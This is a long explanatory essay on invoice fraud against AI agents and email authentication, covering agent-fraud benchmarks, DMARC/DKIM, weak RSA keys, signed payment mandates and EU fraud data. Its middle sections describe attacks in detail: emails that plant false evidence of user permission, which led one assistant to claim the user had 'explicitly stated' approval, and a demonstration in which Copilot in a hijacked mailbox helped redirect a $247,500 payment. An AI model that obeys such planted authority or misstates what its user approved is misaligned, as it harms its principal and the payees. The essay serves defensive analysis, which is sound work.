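A sender's rank seems to matter less than whether the request fits the sender's job. In one case an agent disclosed information to a supposed treasurer but not to a supposed chief financial officer, who is more senior. Wei and colleagues infer that agents assess whether the person would plausibly make the request. One comparison can't establish that, but it agrees with the AgentPhishing result that routine requests are harder to catch than displays of authority. If the inference holds up, the old fraud of posing as the chief executive would work less well on agents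 than posing as a supplier's accounts department.

Evidence is mixed on whether an agent gets better at telling who is giving it instructions as it learns more about its principal's work. In a sample of eight financial cases, Wei and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 78% of the time in 64-turn ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found the opposite with the same model. In their test, a user delegated a limited kind of task to an agent, and the permitted sender then asked for something outside those limits. The agent complied in 30% of cases when this was the sender's first request, but in only 7% when it followed a series of legitimate requests.

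The long conversations in the first experiment made the agent familiar with colleagues and procedures, which the attack then imitated. In the second, earlier legitimate requests showed what the sender normally asked for, so an unusual request stood out. A supplier's request for new bank details might look unusual to an agent whose history includes years of invoices paid into one account, but it might also look like the next step in a conversation with a familiar contact.

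### The right person with the wrong request

Even an agent that always knew who was speaking would need to decide whether to do what they asked. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four agents, each running customer service for a simulated bank, with access to customer records, internal rules and tools that could move money. A second AI system played the fraudulent customer in 107 scenarios. The agents handled between 49% and 65% of the scenarios safely.

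Pai and Xian sum up part of the problem as "authentication is not authorization". The agents did much better at some kinds of fraud than others. Adding up the four agents' results gives 36 attempts for each of these types:

| Type of fraud | Handled safely |
|---|---|
| Commands hidden in records or messages | 27 of 36 |
| False authority, urgency or sympathy | 27 of 36 |
| Account takeover | 24 of 36 |
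| Genuine customer tricked into making a payment | 14 of 36 |
| Moving criminals' money through an account | 5 of 36 |

The agents performed worst when the caller could be who they said they were. In the fourth row, a criminal has deceived a real customer, who passes the identity check and sincerely asks for a payment. The customer with the $48,000 invoice would be in the same position if she told her own agent to pay the new account. The agent would correctly recognise her as its principal, and the money would go to the criminal.

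An agent's result could be unsafe even if the simulated bank lost no money, because passing a scenario might also require the agent to recognise the warning sign, give the right reason for passing the case to a person, and log what it had done. Pai and Xian call their results preliminary. Each agent tried each scenario once, a language model graded the attempts, and no honest customers took part, so an agent could do well by turning everyone away. Both researchers work for LeanMCP, which sells software for AI agents.

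The search tool also gave the agents the bank rules relevant to each case, help that a working agent might not have. When Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest of the four, had to find the rules itself among 698 documents, its score fell from 65% to 51%.

### Will better models solve it?

Newer and more capable models generally did better in these studies. None of the studies tested the flagship models that the leading companies offered by December 2026, so those models would probably fall for the same attacks less often than the failure rates suggest. The rates are a weaker guide to how they would handle new attacks, as the six agents with perfect scores on old phishing emails showed.

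Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some of the problem will remain however good the models become. Suppose that an email says the director has approved a payment, and the agent has no way to check. In one possible world she has approved it. In another she hasn't, and a criminal has written exactly the same email. Everything the agent can see is identical in the two worlds, so it must act with the same probability in both. Call that probability *p*:

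- If the approval is real, the agent wrongly holds back with probability 1 − *p*.
- If the approval is false, the agent wrongly acts with probability *p*.

If an agent has no information that distinguishes real approval emails from false ones, the share of real approvals it blocks and the share of false ones it obeys always add up to 1. An agent that acts on nine in ten of these emails will block a tenth of the real approvals and obey nine-tenths of the false ones. A more intelligent model can't lower the total, because it would still lack that information.

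Their experiments suggest that attackers can often create this situation. They had one AI system write emails to try to make an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply. The assistant's user had asked only for a summary. Ordinary emails claiming authority had succeeded less than 1% of the time. When the attacking system could revise its emails over several rounds, it succeeded in 97% of 150 scenarios, most often by including false evidence that the user had already given permission. In its written reasoning, the assistant then described the permission as something the user had "explicitly stated". Emails that relied on argument alone rarely worked against the same model.

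The attacking system had advantages that a criminal may lack. For example, it could see the assistant's standing instructions and had up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts. But its first email succeeded in 61% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The best reply to the impossibility argument is that an agent can get more evidence than the email itself before deciding whether to act or refuse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that proof of the sender's identity, a question to the user or a look at other records can settle particular cases, and that their theorem doesn't show that indistinguishable cases will always exist. But they maintain that attackers can invent unlimited new stories, while each method of checking covers only some of them.

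For payments, though, the number of stories may not matter much. A customer can forbid her agent to change a supplier's bank details in response to an email, whatever reason the email gives. The rule depends on the action, so a better story doesn't get around it. The rule will delay genuine changes, as the argument predicts, but checking them costs little. If a check takes $100 worth of time and reliably exposes a false request that would otherwise cost $48,000, checking saves money when more than one request in 480 is false.

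Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own results offer some support for plain rules. In 100 scenarios, an internal colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that its principal hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Once the principal had said external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

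Nobody was trying to deceive the agents in that experiment. If a rule exists only in the agent's instructions, a criminal can repeat the attack that worked before by faking evidence that the principal has lifted the rule. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce the rule more firmly, for example by blocking the agent's access to the supplier's bank details or by requiring evidence that an email can't supply. One proposed form of such evidence is a signed mandate, a machine-readable authorisation that the principal has signed.

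### When the intruder is the one logged in

An email assistant normally treats whoever is using the account as its principal. If a criminal takes over the account, the assistant follows the criminal's instructions without any need for prompt injection.

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled demonstration in which testers began with control of one employee's mailbox, which included Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Copilot helped them work out who ran the company and write to the chief executive in the employee's style. That message led to the takeover of the chief executive's account. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, links the demonstration to that August's Black Hat security conference.

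The testers then asked the chief executive's assistant for a summary of recent financial emails. Within seconds it found a payment of $247,500 awaiting final approval. They had the assistant draft a message to the finance team, in the chief executive's usual tone, asking them to change the recipient's bank details. The message came from the real mailbox, referred to a payment that was pending in the simulation, and passed every authentication check. The simulated finance team redirected the money. The testers also intercepted the team's replies, so anyone who wrote back to confirm would have reached the testers instead of the chief executive.

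A human assistant might have wondered why the chief executive needed reminding about her own payments, or why she was working at an odd hour. Copilot had the account's permissions and a reasonable-sounding request, so it could not tell the intruder from the chief executive.

Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, and its demonstration doesn't show how often a real finance team would have paid. The company also says the attack isn't fundamentally new. Criminals have long searched hijacked mailboxes for invoices by hand, and the assistant mainly makes the work faster and the imitation better. That could still matter a lot, because the time and skill needed to study each victim have limited how many companies a criminal can defraud this way.

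The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance also involved a company's own AI tool, but much less is established about the tool's role. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports Binance's account that the attack began with a fake job interview and later involved an altered developer tool and one of the exchange's own AI tools. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and puts it at $6.4 billion. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B*, writes more cautiously that a compromised employee computer and the AI tool "allegedly enabled" the theft.

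The case therefore supports the claim that an intruder can exploit a company's AI tools, but it isn't evidence that an agent mistook a stranger's email for an order. The hackers may have fed the tool misleading text, which would be prompt injection, or used it through an engineer's stolen access, which would be closer to Barracuda's hijacked mailbox. The compromised computer suggests stolen access. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected to the affected engineers. That response also suggests stolen access, although a careful company would probably have done the same in either case.

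## What does a signed email prove about who wrote it?

A public-key signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a secret called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number but can't use that key to make a new signature. If one character of the signed text changes, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly this text, but not that a person read it or agreed with it. In most signed email, the key belongs to the sender's domain, so the signature doesn't identify a person.

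### What the mail servers check

SPF, DKIM and DMARC, the standards behind domain authentication, all rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, where the owner of a domain publishes records that any computer can look up. Suppose the supplier's finance director sends the customer a genuine email:

1. Her company's mail server signs the message with the domain's private key, under the standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The signature covers the body and some of the headers, including the From line. A note attached to it gives the signing domain and where to find the public key.
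2. The server connects to the customer's mail server and gives a return address for bounced mail, which readers rarely see.
3. The customer's server looks up the domain in that return address and finds its Sender Policy Framework (SPF) record, a list of the machines that may send mail for it. SPF passes if the connecting machine is on the list.
4. The customer's server fetches the public key from the signing domain's DNS records and checks the DKIM signature.
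5. The server compares the domains that passed with the domain in the visible From address. If at least one matches, the message passes DMARC, short for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance.

Engineers call the match in the last step "alignment". Without it, a criminal could use his own domain in the hidden return address, pass SPF, and still put the director's address in the From line. By default the match is loose, so the supplier's billing subdomain matches its main domain. The domain's owner can ask for an exact match instead.

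The domain owner also uses the DMARC record to request how receivers handle mail that fails. With a policy of "none", the owner requests no action. With "quarantine", the owner asks receivers to treat the message as suspicious, which usually means sending it to the spam folder, and with "reject", to refuse it. The current version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr, 2026), describes the policy as the owner's preference, which receiving organisations can use when they decide how to handle a message.

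### The four false requests

Each version of the false request for $48,000 gives the customer's server something different to check:

| Version of the request | Domain that passes SPF or DKIM | Domain in the From line | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged address | The criminal's, or none | The supplier's | Fails |
| Look-alike domain | The look-alike | The look-alike | Passes |
| Hijacked account | The supplier's | The supplier's | Passes |
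| Misled or mistaken agent | The supplier's | The supplier's | Passes |

Only the forged address fails the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. A look-alike domain passes because its owner can publish those records for it. In the last two rows, the supplier's own server signs the message because it signs whatever a logged-in account submits, including messages from an agent with permission to send from the director's mailbox.

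An agent that sends through some other mail service might fail the checks, but only until the supplier authorises that service. The failure would reveal a configuration problem but not whether the director meant the message.

DMARC also verifies only the domain in the From address. The rules of the supplier's mail system determine whether a junior clerk there can put the director's address in the From line, and the customer can't see those rules. Domain authentication is therefore only partial evidence of which account sent the message, and it doesn't show who controlled the account, what the principal intended or whether she was entitled to make the request.

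A DMARC check is still useful to an agent that reads the customer's mail. Before the agent treats a message as coming from the supplier, ordinary software can require a DMARC pass and an exact match between the From domain and the domain in the customer's supplier records. The DMARC check catches forged addresses and the exact match catches look-alike domains, without relying on the language model to notice either. The software must take the DMARC result from the customer's own mail server, since a criminal can write "DMARC: pass" anywhere in an email. Messages from a supplier's hijacked account or misled AI agent still meet both requirements.

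### How many domains enforce a policy

The check on forged addresses works well only if the supplier has published a policy telling receivers to act on failures, and most domains haven't. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the million most popular domains in the Tranco ranking. Of these, 458,467 had a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of those records asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. That is about 215,000 domains, or just over a fifth of the million. The enforcing share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in the previous 30 days.

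The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contained only a policy of "none". It included no request for the reports that owners could use to see who is sending mail in their domain's name. Berezin thinks such records are starter policies that people copied and never revisited.

Less popular domains are less likely to publish or enforce DMARC. DMARCguard, a vendor, scanned 5.5 million domains in early 2026 and found DMARC records on 30.4% and enforcement on 12.8%. SPF is more common. DMARCguard found it on 56.0% of domains, close to the 56.5% that *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) measured across 12 million. Without DMARC, though, SPF checks only the hidden return address.

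Even companies that handle large invoices often leave their domains open to forgery. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026. Of these, 29% had no DMARC, and another 31% had a DMARC policy of "none".

A mandate that requires enforcement can change this quickly. In 2017 the United States government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards within a year and to set DMARC to "reject". According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), DMARC adoption at those agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months.

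Google requires less. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them. In November 2025 Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Berezin points out that the 2024 rules required bulk senders to have a DMARC record but not to enforce it. Many domain owners published a record and did not enforce it.

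Google nevertheless reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages and that senders sent 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, which cites Forbes. An earlier requirement for some form of authentication had already reduced unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Valimail sells DMARC services, but the figures come from Google.

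These figures measure unauthenticated mail, which isn't the same as fraud. The count falls when a legitimate newsletter sets up DKIM or a spammer gives up. A criminal who writes to one accounts department from a properly configured look-alike domain doesn't affect the count, because his mail is authenticated. Google's requirements also apply to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, while an accounts department normally uses a work account.

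None of these measurements links DMARC enforcement to BEC losses. Testing for a link would require comparing fraud at companies whose suppliers enforce a policy with fraud at similar companies whose suppliers don't. National totals can't replace that comparison. Reported BEC losses dipped in 2024, when Google's rules took effect, and rose again in 2025, but criminals may have moved to look-alike domains in the meantime.

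I would expect a modest effect at best.

 

Enforcement can stop only fraud that forges the supplier's address, and a fraudster can cheaply register a look-alike domain instead. The supplier also has less incentive to set up enforcement because much of the protection goes to the customer. A customer can't switch on "reject" for its supplier's domain, but it can require the supplier to do so as a condition of doing business.

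### Keys that a criminal could break

A forged address can pass a DKIM check if the forger obtains the domain's private key. Almost all DKIM keys use RSA, in which the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can calculate the private key and sign mail from any address on the domain.

On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit challenge number and published the result in *RSA-896* (2026). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that it was the second factoring record in 16 days. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with fleets of data-centre GPUs. A 1024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, by the usual estimate for the fastest general factoring method.

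Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. Keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure.

Another attack from September matters less for email because DKIM signatures have padding, the fixed formatting that software normally adds before signing. Researchers forged 1024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key, using 1,380 core-years of computing over five months. Schneier explains in *New Attack Against RSA* (2026) that the method works only on signatures without padding.

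More than 200,000 popular domains probably still had 1024-bit DKIM keys in mid-2024. The software developer Andreas Wulf and his team checked the million most popular domains and found DKIM records for about 475,000. heise online's *Emails* says almost half of the keys had 1024 bits or fewer, and SIDN's *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack* says only 1,726 had fewer than 1024. Some of these keys may no longer be in use, and some owners will have upgraded since.

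The shares differ in other collections. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* found that most DKIM keys had 1024 bits, while *Most DKIM Keys Seen in 2021 Were 2K RSA* (2022) counted about twice as many 2048-bit keys as 1024-bit ones in a commercial dataset. The certificate system for websites, by contrast, deprecated 1024-bit RSA over a decade ago (McPherrin, 2026, *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*).

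A criminal planning one $48,000 fraud would hardly use a data centre to break a 1024-bit key when a look-alike domain costs a few dollars. Breaking the key makes more sense against a large company, because one broken key can sign mail from every address on the domain until the owner replaces it. The DKIM standard doesn't require owners to replace keys.

Some domains use keys that anyone can break. In late 2024 Wulf's team cracked a 512-bit key on a rented server for about €8 and used it to send a forged email. In *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time*, robin (2026) scanned the top million domains and found about 2,500 keys shorter than 1024 bits and 18 private keys that owners had published in DNS by mistake. Another 96 domains used keys from a faulty version of the OpenSSL cryptography library, which between 2006 and 2008 could produce only 32,768 different keys of each type on a given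 kind of computer, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

Receiving servers can refuse short keys, but not all do. In tests by Red Sift, an email security company, 6 of 19 mailbox providers still accepted 512-bit keys (Misle, 2026).

Domain owners have one good reason to hesitate over longer DKIM keys, which is that checks using them sometimes fail on legitimate email. Hager and Petrlic (2026), in *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, sent 109,649 identical, correctly authenticated emails to Microsoft and Google accounts over four months. With 1024-bit keys, no DKIM checks failed. With 2048-bit keys, 8–9% of checks failed with a temporary error on domains that used Amazon's DNS service, compared with only 0.1–0.2% on domains that used Cloudflare's. The failures affected only mail to Microsoft.

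Hager and Petrlic traced the errors to Microsoft's handling of long DNS replies. A 2048-bit key makes Amazon's reply longer than 512 bytes. A company that sends thousands of invoices may worry more about losing some of them than about someone factoring its key. It can largely avoid both problems by using 2048-bit keys with a DNS service that gives short replies.

### Signing as a person

A personal message signature uses an individual's key instead of the domain's. The two standards in use are S/MIME and OpenPGP. With S/MIME, a company called a certificate authority issues a certificate that links a public key to an email address, and sometimes to a verified name. With OpenPGP, people exchange public keys themselves or rely on others to vouch for the keys.

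If the director always signs her email and the customer expects a signature, an email that forges her address is easy to spot because the criminal doesn't have her key. Email from a look-alike domain is harder to spot. The domain's owner can get a valid S/MIME certificate for the look-alike address, so the customer's mail program will report a valid signature even though the director didn't send the email.

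Whether someone who hijacks the director's email account can sign with her key depends on where it is stored. A thief who has only her password can't use a key on a hardware token in her desk. But some mail services store users' keys on their own servers and sign automatically, so the password may be enough. The thief may also be able to get a new certificate, since certificate authorities issue the most basic kind to anyone who can answer a message sent to the mailbox. The customer would notice only if its software had saved the old key and warned about the change.

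An email from the misled agent passes the signature check whenever the agent can use the director's key. Suppose she leaves her mail program unlocked with automatic signing on, and her agent uses it to announce the wrong bank account. The program computes the signature just as it would if she had typed the message. Checking the signature cannot distinguish the two cases, however strong the key, because the signature depends only on the text and the key. If the mail service does the signing, the agent can get the same result through her logged-in session.

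A hardware token that needs a touch for each signature would keep the agent from signing alone. Unlike an automatic signature, the touch shows that someone was at the desk, but the director could touch the token without reading what she signs.

### Why so few people sign

Researchers have known since the 1990s that ordinary users struggle with personal keys. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP 5.0, the program OpenPGP descends from. Only a third managed it, and three people accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti and colleagues (2015) tested a newer tool, Mailvelope, on ten pairs of users, and only one pair succeeded.

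Both tests included encryption, which is harder than signing because the sender first needs the recipient's key. *Johnny 2* (Garfinkel and Miller, 2005) looked more closely at what signatures do for the reader. The test program created keys and signed messages automatically, and coloured each incoming message according to whether its signer was already known. Users became significantly less likely to fall for impersonation overall, but attacks from addresses they had never seen before still worked. This suggests that signatures may not expose look-alike domains.

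Mail programs have also displayed false signatures as genuine. Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2019), in *Johnny, you are fired!*, tested ways to fake a valid signature without breaking any cryptography. They succeeded against 14 of 20 programs that supported OpenPGP and 15 of 22 that supported S/MIME. Some programs accepted a valid signature by one person on a message that appeared to come from another. In other cases, the researchers used the email's formatting to imitate the mark a program shows beside a verified message.

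Those counts describe software from 2019, and the researchers reported the flaws to its developers. An AI agent faces a related risk if it believes a sentence such as "signature verified" in the body of an email. It should get the result from the software that checked the signature, as with DMARC.

Very few people sign their email. Stransky and colleagues (2022), in *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, analysed 81.6 million emails from 37,089 users at a German university. Only 5.46% of the users had ever used S/MIME or OpenPGP, and 2.8% of the emails were signed. The rate may well be higher at a bank or defence contractor, but an accounts clerk at an ordinary company has no reason to suspect an unsigned email. A criminal can therefore leave the signature out, unless the customer and supplier have agreed that the customer will ignore unsigned requests.

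AI agents could make signing much easier, and therefore more common, by obtaining certificates, renewing them and signing every message. But an agent that does all this for the director needs access to her key, so her signature would be weaker evidence that she wrote the message.

### An address, a key or a header for the agent

If the agent had its own address and key, the customer could at least see that software sent the message. The customer could then accept delivery dates from the agent but refuse changes to bank details. The supplier could also revoke the agent's key after a mistake without replacing the director's.

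The agent should preferably send from an address on the supplier's domain. If it sends from its developer's domain instead, a DMARC pass shows only that the message came from that domain, and the customer has to find out some other way whether the agent works for the director.

Email has long had a way to record that one party sent a message for another. Under RFC 5322, the email format standard, a secretary who sends a message for her boss puts her own address in the Sender field and the boss's in the From field. An agent could do the same, but DMARC ignores the Sender field and many readers never see it. Another field, Auto-Submitted, marks automatic messages, mainly so that other automatic systems don't reply to them.

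Both fields depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in. Their absence doesn't show that a person wrote the message, since a hijacker will leave them out and a badly configured agent may too. Separate keys have the same limitation, because the customer can trust that a message signed with the director's key came from her only if her agent cannot use her account or key.

The supplier's mail system could make the label more dependable by adding it automatically. The system can detect when a message arrives through an app's permission, such as Microsoft's Mail.Send. It could record this in a header covered by the DKIM signature, so that the customer could check that the supplier's system had added it. The system would still fail to label messages from an agent that opens webmail in a browser under the director's login, and it would label some messages that the director typed herself in an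 ordinary mail app.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is working on a successor to DKIM. The draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), reached its ninth numbered revision on 1 November and isn't yet a standard. It mainly addresses mail that passes through forwarders and mailing lists. Genuine messages sent this way can fail the existing checks, because a forwarder's machine usually isn't on the original domain's SPF list and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. Herr (2026), in *DKIM2 Best Practices*, identifies this as the most common shortcoming of the older standards.

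DKIM2 could make domain owners more willing to choose "reject", since fewer genuine messages would fail. It wouldn't change the result for the look-alike domain, the hijacked account or the misled agent. Clayton and colleagues write that a domain owner uses it to "document that it has handled an email message". The supplier's server handles the director's messages and her agent's in the same way. A signature could show that she authorised a payment to a particular account only if it covered that permission and her agent couldn't produce it alone.

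## Can a signature show that a person authorised this particular instruction?

When a mail server signs the finance director's email, the signature covers whatever text her account sent. A signed mandate instead sets out what an agent is permitted to do and within what limits. A mandate for the $48,000 invoice could name the receiving account, the amount and an expiry date, and the customer's software could check the payment against each of these before making it.

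If the customer pays only against a mandate signed by the director, the wording of the email matters much less. A criminal who imitates her style perfectly still needs her signature on his account number. The protection depends on how well access to signing is controlled, and it fails if the director signs something she has misunderstood.

### An identity for the user, another for the agent

South and colleagues' proposed design for delegating to AI agents builds on two standards that many login buttons and app permissions already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to her data at another without sharing her password. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who the user is. The director normally uses OAuth when she connects an AI agent to her mailbox.

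Their design uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

- The user's ID token describes the human user. Her identity provider, the service that checks her login, issues it just as it would for an ordinary sign-in.
- The agent's ID token identifies the particular agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token gives the agent permission to act for the user. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. The user signs it.

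The delegation token also refers to the two ID tokens, for example by including a hash of each. A hash is a short value calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so nobody can attach the director's permission to a different agent without detection. With all three tokens, a company can check whom the agent acts for and what it may do, which an email from the director's account doesn't show.

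Specifying what a permission covers is harder than signing it. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as which folders an agent can open, from limits on tasks, such as which reports it may write. They recommend starting with resources because ordinary software can enforce those limits even after someone has tricked the language model. But a mailbox is a single resource, so permission to send from it covers both an email about a delivery date and one about a change of bank details, and software has to interpret the message to tell them apart.

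They suggest that a language model could translate a user's plain-language limits into formal rules, which the user would then review. They leave the reliability of this translation to future work. Payments are easier to limit than email because a payment has separate fields for the payee and the amount.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It lets shops and payment companies check that a user authorised what her shopping agent is trying to buy. More than 60 firms supported it at launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Work on the standard has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

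The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates. A Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. AP2's *Flow Examples* set out what happens when the user is present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the items and prices.
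2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the contents, confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds her card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the basket it signed, then takes the payment.

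Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed basket. If someone raises the price or swaps an item after the user approves, the hashes no longer match and the merchant must refuse the order. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a companion standard for shopping by AI agents, also requires the signed checkout to include the merchant's signature. The signatures can then serve as evidence of what each side agreed to if there is a dispute.

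If the user will be away at the time of purchase, she signs limits beforehand instead of a finished basket. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of asking for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 calls the signed limits an open mandate, which includes the agent's public key. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase with its own key and presents both mandates. The merchant and the payment company check both signatures and whether the purchase fits the limits. A sample open mandate for a pair of trainers lasts one hour.

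In the user-absent case, her signature shows that she permitted purchases of a certain kind, but not that she chose this one. It also protects her only as far as software can test her limits. A price ceiling is easy to test, but "near the main stage" has to be turned into something like a list of acceptable ticket types, and the agent drafts that list.

AP2 also allows a "Trusted Agent Provider" arrangement, in which the company that supplies the agent obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. The signature is then the company's assurance that the user agreed. A merchant may rely on that assurance from a large company, but it is weaker evidence than a signature made with a key that only the user can operate.

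Visa's narrower Trusted Agent Protocol uses a signature on a web request to let a merchant check that the request comes from a recognised agent. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* dates the protocol's launch to October 2025 and contrasts it with AP2, which conveys what the user authorised. In the director's case, Visa's kind of check would confirm that her genuine agent had made the request, even if a criminal had misled the agent.

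### Checking again at the moment of payment

A signature stays mathematically valid even if the facts behind it change. A director may, for example, sign a payment mandate on Monday and leave the company on Wednesday. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a system that checks her authority again just before the payment is made. They are executives of ChainIT, which is developing the system, and they report no tests of it.

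Each organisation would keep a current record of who may authorise which payments. When someone proposes a payment, software turns the details into a single hash, which Blackburn and colleagues call a digest. In slightly shortened form:

digest = Hash(payer, source account, payee, destination account, amount, currency, invoice, fees, nonce, start time, expiry)

The nonce is a number that the system uses only once, so even two identical payments to the same supplier have different digests. People see the payment details on a screen, then approve the digest. The system then issues a credential that can release this one payment, once, within seconds or minutes. Finally, software at the bank or payment company recalculates the digest from the instruction it is about to send. It releases the money only if the digests match, the approvals and authority are still current, and nobody has used the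 credential.

Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a $60,000 wire to a long-standing supplier that needs approval from a finance director and a colleague. If someone changes the receiving account after the director has approved, the digest changes and both people must approve again. This would stop a criminal who can alter a payment file between approval and transmission, but it wouldn't help if the false account was already in the file when the director looked at it. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge this, and the first remaining risk they list is an authorised person who has been deceived about the beneficiary or the invoice.

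An agent in this system can make routine payments alone, but a new payee or a changed destination account always needs a person's approval. The agent can propose a payment without having unrestricted access to the bank account. Most banks' systems can't yet read these credentials, so a separate gateway in front of them would have to run the final check.

### The $48,000 mandate

Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, and its finance director signs a mandate for the customer:

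| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier's legal name |
| Receiving account | The new account number |
| Amount | $48,000, for one numbered invoice |
| Expiry | Seven days after signing |
| Use | Once |
| Signer | The finance director, with a key the customer already has on file |

The signer's agent can draft the mandate, but she signs it on a separate device that displays the account number and requires her fingerprint. The customer's software checks the signature against the saved key and compares every field of the mandate with the payment. It then checks with the supplier's server that the mandate is still valid, and records the mandate as used.

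The four false versions of the request do much worse against this than they did against the checks on ordinary email:

| Version of the request | Why the mandate stops it | How it could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Forged address | The criminal has no key | The customer makes an exception and pays without a mandate |
| Look-alike domain | The criminal's key isn't the one on file | The customer accepts his key as the director's new one |
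| Hijacked account | The thief has her mailbox but not her device | He can sign, or replace her key, through the mailbox |
| Misled or mistaken agent | The agent can't sign alone | The director signs the wrong account number, or gave the agent a broad permission |

The middle two rows share a weakness. A criminal who can't forge the director's signature can still write that she has a new phone and enclose a new key. This is the same trick as emailing new bank details, and the customer needs a way to check the new key that doesn't depend on the email. The risk is smaller than with bank details only because keys should change less often and the customer can treat every change as suspicious.

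In the bottom row, the signature can be genuine. If the agent copies an account number from the wrong document and the director approves it, her signature covers the wrong number, so the protection depends on how carefully she read it. She might also have signed a standing permission that lets her agent tell customers where to pay. The agent's mistake then falls within its authority, and the customer's software detects no problem.

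The customer could also use a mandate to limit her own agent. A mandate to pay a supplier's invoices would allow a payment to the false account if it identified the supplier only by name, but would block it if it listed the account already on file. In AP2's published example, permitted merchants are listed by name and website. That suits a shop, but invoice fraud typically combines the right name with the wrong account. AP2 allows developers to define new kinds of limit, so they could add account numbers.

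None of this helps if the customer believes the email and signs a mandate for the new account herself. Her agent then has real authority to pay the criminal. European banks have several years of figures on payments that people correctly authorised after being tricked.

### What Europe's linked codes have stopped

European law has required banks to use strong customer authentication since 2020. With some exemptions, the payer has to prove her identity in two independent ways, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, Blackburn and colleagues note, the authentication code must also be tied to the specific amount and payee. If malicious software changes the account after the payer confirms, the code no longer works. A European bank transfer therefore already has the central feature of a payment mandate.

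The European Banking Authority (EBA), which regulates the EU's banks, and the European Central Bank (ECB) publish fraud figures for the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Their latest edition, EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), puts payment fraud at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% in a year. Bank transfers and cards account for most of it:

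| | Bank transfers | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in 2024 | €2.5 billion | €1.3 billion |
| Change from 2023 | +24% | +4% |
| Fraud per €100,000 paid | about €1 | about €33 |
| Fraud rate with strong authentication, compared with payments without it | Higher | Lower |

Card payments that used strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those that didn't. The fraud rate was also about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where strong authentication may not be required, than for domestic payments. Strong authentication probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because buying from a distant website differs from paying a local shop in other ways.

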